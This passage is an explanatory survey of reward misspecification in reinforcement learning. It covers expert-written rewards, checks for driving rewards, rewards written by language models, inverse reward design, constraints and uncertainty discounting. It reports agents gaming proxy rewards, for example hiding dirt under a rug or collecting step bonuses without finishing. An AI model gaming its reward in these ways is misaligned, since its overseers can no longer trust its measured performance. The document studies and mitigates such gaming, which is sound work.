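The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the faithful one. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent passed when they were in opposite corners, so more than half of the experts had written a misspecified reward for a grid with at most 36 cells.

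One participant set the reward at −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and 1 when it was neither. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to stay at the water and remain hungry.

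Most participants (83 per cent) chose the rewards by asking how good each condition was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time. Not being thirsty is good mainly because it allows the agent to eat, so rewarding that condition for its own sake repeats the mistake of Marklund's designer, who rewarded preparation as if it were the goal.

The study also reports that 68 per cent of the participants it could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their rewards, meaning that they had tried and abandoned a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A lead of only 20,000 hunger-free steps, 2 per cent of the possible total, counted as clearly better, but some leads were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward with which DDQN collected 138,092 hunger-free steps and submitted one with which it collected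 1,031.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

A designer can find many faults in a reward function by calculating a few returns before training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

| Fault to look for | What they found in the driving papers |
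|---|---|
| Rewards for how to drive instead of for results | Clearly present in 13 of 19 |
| A ranking of two trips that people would reverse | Present in 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Present in 9 of 9 |
| A loophole that agents can learn | One mild case, a car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Something important left out | No count |
| The same result counted twice | No count |
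| Tuning by trial and error | Reported by all 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | Present in 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others as a warning. Some reward functions included guidance on how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers with such guidance in detail, and none separated it from the true reward or used a safe form, such as potential-based shaping.

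Researchers compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for one that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 2 and staying parked returns 0, so the reward favours the crash. Seven of the nine rewards for which the researchers could calculate both returns also favoured the crash.

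A larger penalty can pass this test and still be far too small. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is better than staying parked. The break-even success rate $p$ satisfies

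$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0$$

This gives $p = 5/6$, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, driving earns more reward than parking for any driver who covers more than 55 kilometres per crash. To require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set a penalty of about 100,000.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with American accident figures. Even under the strictest reward, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable. The estimate is rough, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

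One objection is that an untrained agent would learn not to move under a huge penalty, much as it did under the fuel penalty in Mountain Car. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its full value during training. Either way, the final reward still reflects the right tolerance of risk.

These checks are limited because people have to do them by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can manually confirm that a complex driving reward contains no incentive for bad behaviour, and it found no comprehensive automatic alternative. Passing all eight checks therefore doesn't show that a reward is sound. Still, comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few minutes, and most of the published rewards in the review failed that check.

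### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code. Eureka, a system from 2024, generates hundreds of candidate rewards for simulated robots, tests them in parallel and uses the results to write better ones. Text2Reward, from the same year, turns a description of the task into a dense reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* calls the results of both systems impressive but notes that they provide little information about why a generated reward fails.

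The paper examines such failures in small gridworlds where an agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task, and PPO trained an agent with that reward. In a second version, Claude could revise the reward function up to three times.

Before each revision, a program trained an agent for 500 attempts and compared its average reward with its success rate. If the reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the program warned that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both figures were below 0.1, it warned that the added rewards might be too weak. The language model received any warnings along with the figures and its previous code.

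The table gives the average success rate at the end of training over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | Written once | Written and revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

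Rewards written in a single attempt were unreliable. When the researchers trained repeatedly on one DoorKey reward, the success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across different rewards written from the same instructions. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where plain PPO already succeeded fairly often, the added rewards lowered the average success rate.

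Two kinds of mistake recurred. In one, which the researchers call reward flooding, small rewards at each step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps added up to as much as the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts. In the other, the language model made errors about the environment's code, such as using the wrong number for an action. These errors disappeared from the final reward functions when the instructions fully described the code.

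The revisions seem to have worked largely because the instructions included a fixed list of common mistakes. With only the training figures and a request to improve the reward, the success rate was 68.6 per cent in DoorKey and 11.5 per cent in KeyCorridor. Adding the list, but no warnings about the particular reward, raised these rates to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The full procedure did better still, but the further gains could be due to chance.

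In a stricter test, three language models received the list and a full description of the code from the start, and revision gave no statistically clear benefit in any of six comparisons. With Claude Opus 5, the average in KeyCorridor rose from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent after revision, while with Haiku it fell from 52.1 to 46.5. A designer who uses this method should therefore begin with good instructions, which require almost no extra resources, and treat repeated revision as optional.

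The automatic warnings can also do harm. In two simulated running tasks, the environment had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 alongside average rewards of around 2,000. It warned of reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, agents trained this way reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the environment's ordinary reward for the same total number of attempts.

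### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer who has no measure of success can ask someone who knows the task to rank some examples of behaviour. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward agrees with such a ranking:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

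In the driving example, the reward ranks a successful trip first, then the driver who crashes on one trip in ten, then the parked car, and last the certain crash. A person would probably rank the parked car above the risky driver. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

The designer can calculate the coefficient without a true reward and without training an agent. In tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged, provided that the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. But the coefficient counts every disagreement equally. A reward whose only mistake was ranking the parked car above the successful trip would also score 0.67, although the best policy under that reward would be never to drive.

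Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose the reward that produced the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 attempts came from the task's true metric, so it had none of the mistakes or doubts of a human ranking. The study also did not count the time needed to produce such a ranking.

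Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. Eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of the reward, and six of them could see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

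The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The average of 20 per cent had a standard error of 20 points, which is what one perfect reward and four useless ones would give. The coefficient also saved little work, since people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 without it.

The same paper therefore proposes letting a program learn the reward. The program maximises a smooth version of the coefficient:

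$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\left(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\right)\right]$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two attempts, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function responds to the difference between the returns. The tanh function keeps each pair's contribution between −1 and 1, so one mistaken judgement cannot outweigh many correct ones. On three simulated control tasks, rewards learned this way did at least as well as those from the standard method.

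The coefficient's reliability depends on the sample of behaviour used to calculate it. In Hungry Thirsty, results from 12 attempts, which make 66 pairs, closely matched those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a realistic racing game the coefficient reliably predicted later preferences between trained agents only when the set of comparisons was large enough. Its design experiments collected ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, probably too few. If none of the sampled behaviour exploits a loophole in the reward, the coefficient can be 1 even though an agent trained on that reward will exploit it.

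### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could also allow for mistakes by its designer. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on lawns and paths, where it behaves well. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and drives through it.

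Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $J_R(\tilde R)$ be the true return that an agent earns there by following the written reward $\tilde R$, if the true reward is $R$. Then

$$P(\tilde R \mid R) \propto e^{\beta J_R(\tilde R)}$$

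The number $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that lava is harmless or that crossing it carries a penalty of 20. The training environment contained no lava, so the written reward fits both possibilities equally well, and the robot still considers them equally likely. Now suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10 and each step carries a penalty of 1. A direct route of four steps crosses lava, and a detour around it takes eight steps.

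| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | −14 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The written reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that took the reward literally would choose the direct route, while one that considered both possibilities would take the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds like this one. They combined it with cautious planning, which avoids actions that could turn out badly under some plausible reward. These robots did substantially better than robots that followed the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of where the target was during training but conflicting readings in some cells later. The literal robot followed the sensor that its reward happened to use, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors indicated.

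The main drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless. If the lava were only red paving, the detour would reduce the robot's reward by 4 for no benefit, and a robot in a varied environment might make such detours constantly. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because in principle the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer could have written. The researchers therefore used approximations.

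The robot also needs a suitable set of candidates for the true reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can differ from the set of reward functions the designer chose from, but the robot must have a prior probability for each candidate. If none of the candidates penalizes lava, the robot will drive through it.

As Booth and colleagues also conclude, the Hungry Thirsty study gives some support to the central assumption, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But 17 per cent of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts, so a robot that trusted its designer too much would sometimes infer the wrong goal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by asking for a separate reward for each training environment and inferring one true reward from all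 of them. It assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, which would be false if the designer rewarded drinking in every environment.

### Constraints in place of penalty weights

The driving example needed a crash penalty of about 100,000 to express an acceptable level of risk. A designer could state that level directly by requiring the agent to maximise its reward while keeping the expected cost $C$ below a limit $d$:

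$$\max_\pi \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

For a car, $C$ could be the number of crashes per kilometre. A common way to solve such problems is to subtract $\lambda C$ from the reward and let the algorithm adjust the weight $\lambda$, raising it while $C$ is above the limit the designer chose and lowering it when $C$ is below.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies a simpler version to a robot in a five-by-five room with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry one patch at a time to the bin or hide dirt under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the proxy reward is the change in that count. The true reward is 1 for each patch delivered to the bin.

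The cost is 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Every patch that stops looking dirty must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, so over a whole attempt

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

Osei trained one robot on the proxy and another on the proxy minus twice the cost. Both also received potential-based shaping to help them find the dirt and the bin. The table gives the results for the final policies.

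| Patches of dirt | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No longer visible to the sensor | 2 | 3 |
| Delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Under a rug | 2 | 0 |
| Still in the robot's grip at the end | 0 | 1 |

The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, because covering a patch now brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. Osei says the final policy left no abandoned dirt either, but the measured cost was 1 and the robot had covered nothing, so it must have been carrying one patch when time ran out.

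The result is less impressive than it seems because, by the equation, a designer who can measure the proxy and the cost exactly can subtract the cost from the proxy to get the true reward. Leaving out shaping and discounting, the second robot's total reward equalled the true reward minus the cost. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer knows every exploit and can detect it, and such a designer could also have rewarded deliveries directly.

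Unlike the first robot, the second also learned from 20 demonstrations of cleaning without cheating, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the robot trained on the proxy. This suggests that although the penalty removed the incentive to cheat, the robot still needed help to discover the longer sequence of moves that earns reward by cleaning properly.

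Osei used a fixed weight of 2, not a strict limit, and tested only one room. If the cost were strictly limited to $K$, the equation would guarantee that the true reward in every attempt was at least the proxy reward minus $K$. Nobody has yet tested this on a trained robot in this environment. In other tasks, a limit applies only to the costs that the designer has thought to count. If the robot could push dirt behind a cupboard, neither the limit nor the equation would cover that.

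Very low limits are also hard to check. A developer who wants fewer than one crash per 100,000 kilometres has to observe several times that distance to get a useful estimate of the crash rate, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation or near misses.

### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

Some remedies don't require a list of exploits. The penalties on changes in actions or visited states keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, whether or not the reward is reliable there. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead makes the agent cautious about actions whose value is in doubt. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and chooses the action with the highest score:

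$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards given by several human judges. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 2 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5, so the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. The agent prefers an action with $\mu=5$ and $\sigma_m+\sigma_h=0.5$, which scores 3.3, to one with $\mu=8$ and $\sigma_m+\sigma_h=3$, which scores 2.

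The main test was a gridworld with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a misleading reward of 4. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, DQN agents visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 attempts. Agents with the new scores visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. On a smaller grid, DQN agents visited traps about 16 times per attempt. Using only the disagreement between value estimates reduced this to 4, using only the judges' disagreement reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it almost to 0.

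The judges in this test were simulated, and the researcher made the noisiest one five times as variable at the traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the places the agent was supposed to avoid. Real judges might not disagree, because they could all be fooled in the same way, as people were by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A city that rewards average speed would have the same problem, since its sensors could all give the same reading even if average speed was the wrong measure.

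The agent avoided the traps but still didn't do the task well. In the smaller grid, its average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, but the shortest route to the goal would earn about 9. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return after training, but by its definition the gap was 13.1. Keeping several estimates made training take two to three times as much computation.

Another weakness of the formula is that uncertainty makes an action with a negative value score higher. An action with an average value of −10 and a disagreement of 4 scores −2, while one with an average value of −3 and no disagreement scores −3, so the agent would choose the first. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement would avoid this, but the paper rejects subtraction for other reasons, including the risk that it suppresses the reward too abruptly.

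### Logging the true metric separately

Whichever method a designer uses, the simplest safeguard is to record the true metric throughout training and keep it separate from the training reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and any added guidance separately, then reporting the return under each. Most of the eight driving papers with added rewards that they examined in detail compared policies by measures other than return, such as collisions. If a paper reports frequent collisions but not the return, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward didn't discourage crashes enough.

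With both figures, the designer can usually narrow down the cause.

| Training reward | True metric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working so far |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The reward favours the wrong behaviour |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The agent rarely finds rewards, or they barely differ between attempts |

High reward with low success can be temporary, because an agent may collect rewards for progress well before it first succeeds. In a small test on KeyCorridor, removing the automatic warning for this pattern raised the final success rate from 71 to 100 per cent. The test used only three runs per version, but it suggests that designers should look at what the agent is doing before changing the reward.

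The metric becomes less reliable as a check once the designer has used it to choose among many rewards. The chosen reward may have scored well partly by luck or because it suited one learning rate. The designer can test it more fairly by training new agents with different random seeds, different settings and, if possible, another algorithm. This test would have exposed many of the overfitted rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study.

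A program can compute the true metric in Hungry Thirsty, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric is often hard to specify. A metric for driving would have to combine safety, travel time, comfort, fuel, the law and the interests of people outside the car, and those people don't agree on the weights. The quality of a language model's answers is equally hard to reduce to one number. In such tasks, a designer can still collect human judgements of sampled behaviour and keep some of them out of training as an independent check.

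Partial measures can also help if the designer records several of them. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble shortens this distance but may prevent collisions and so lengthen the distance between them. The same car could therefore score worse on one measure and better on the other with a more cautious driver.
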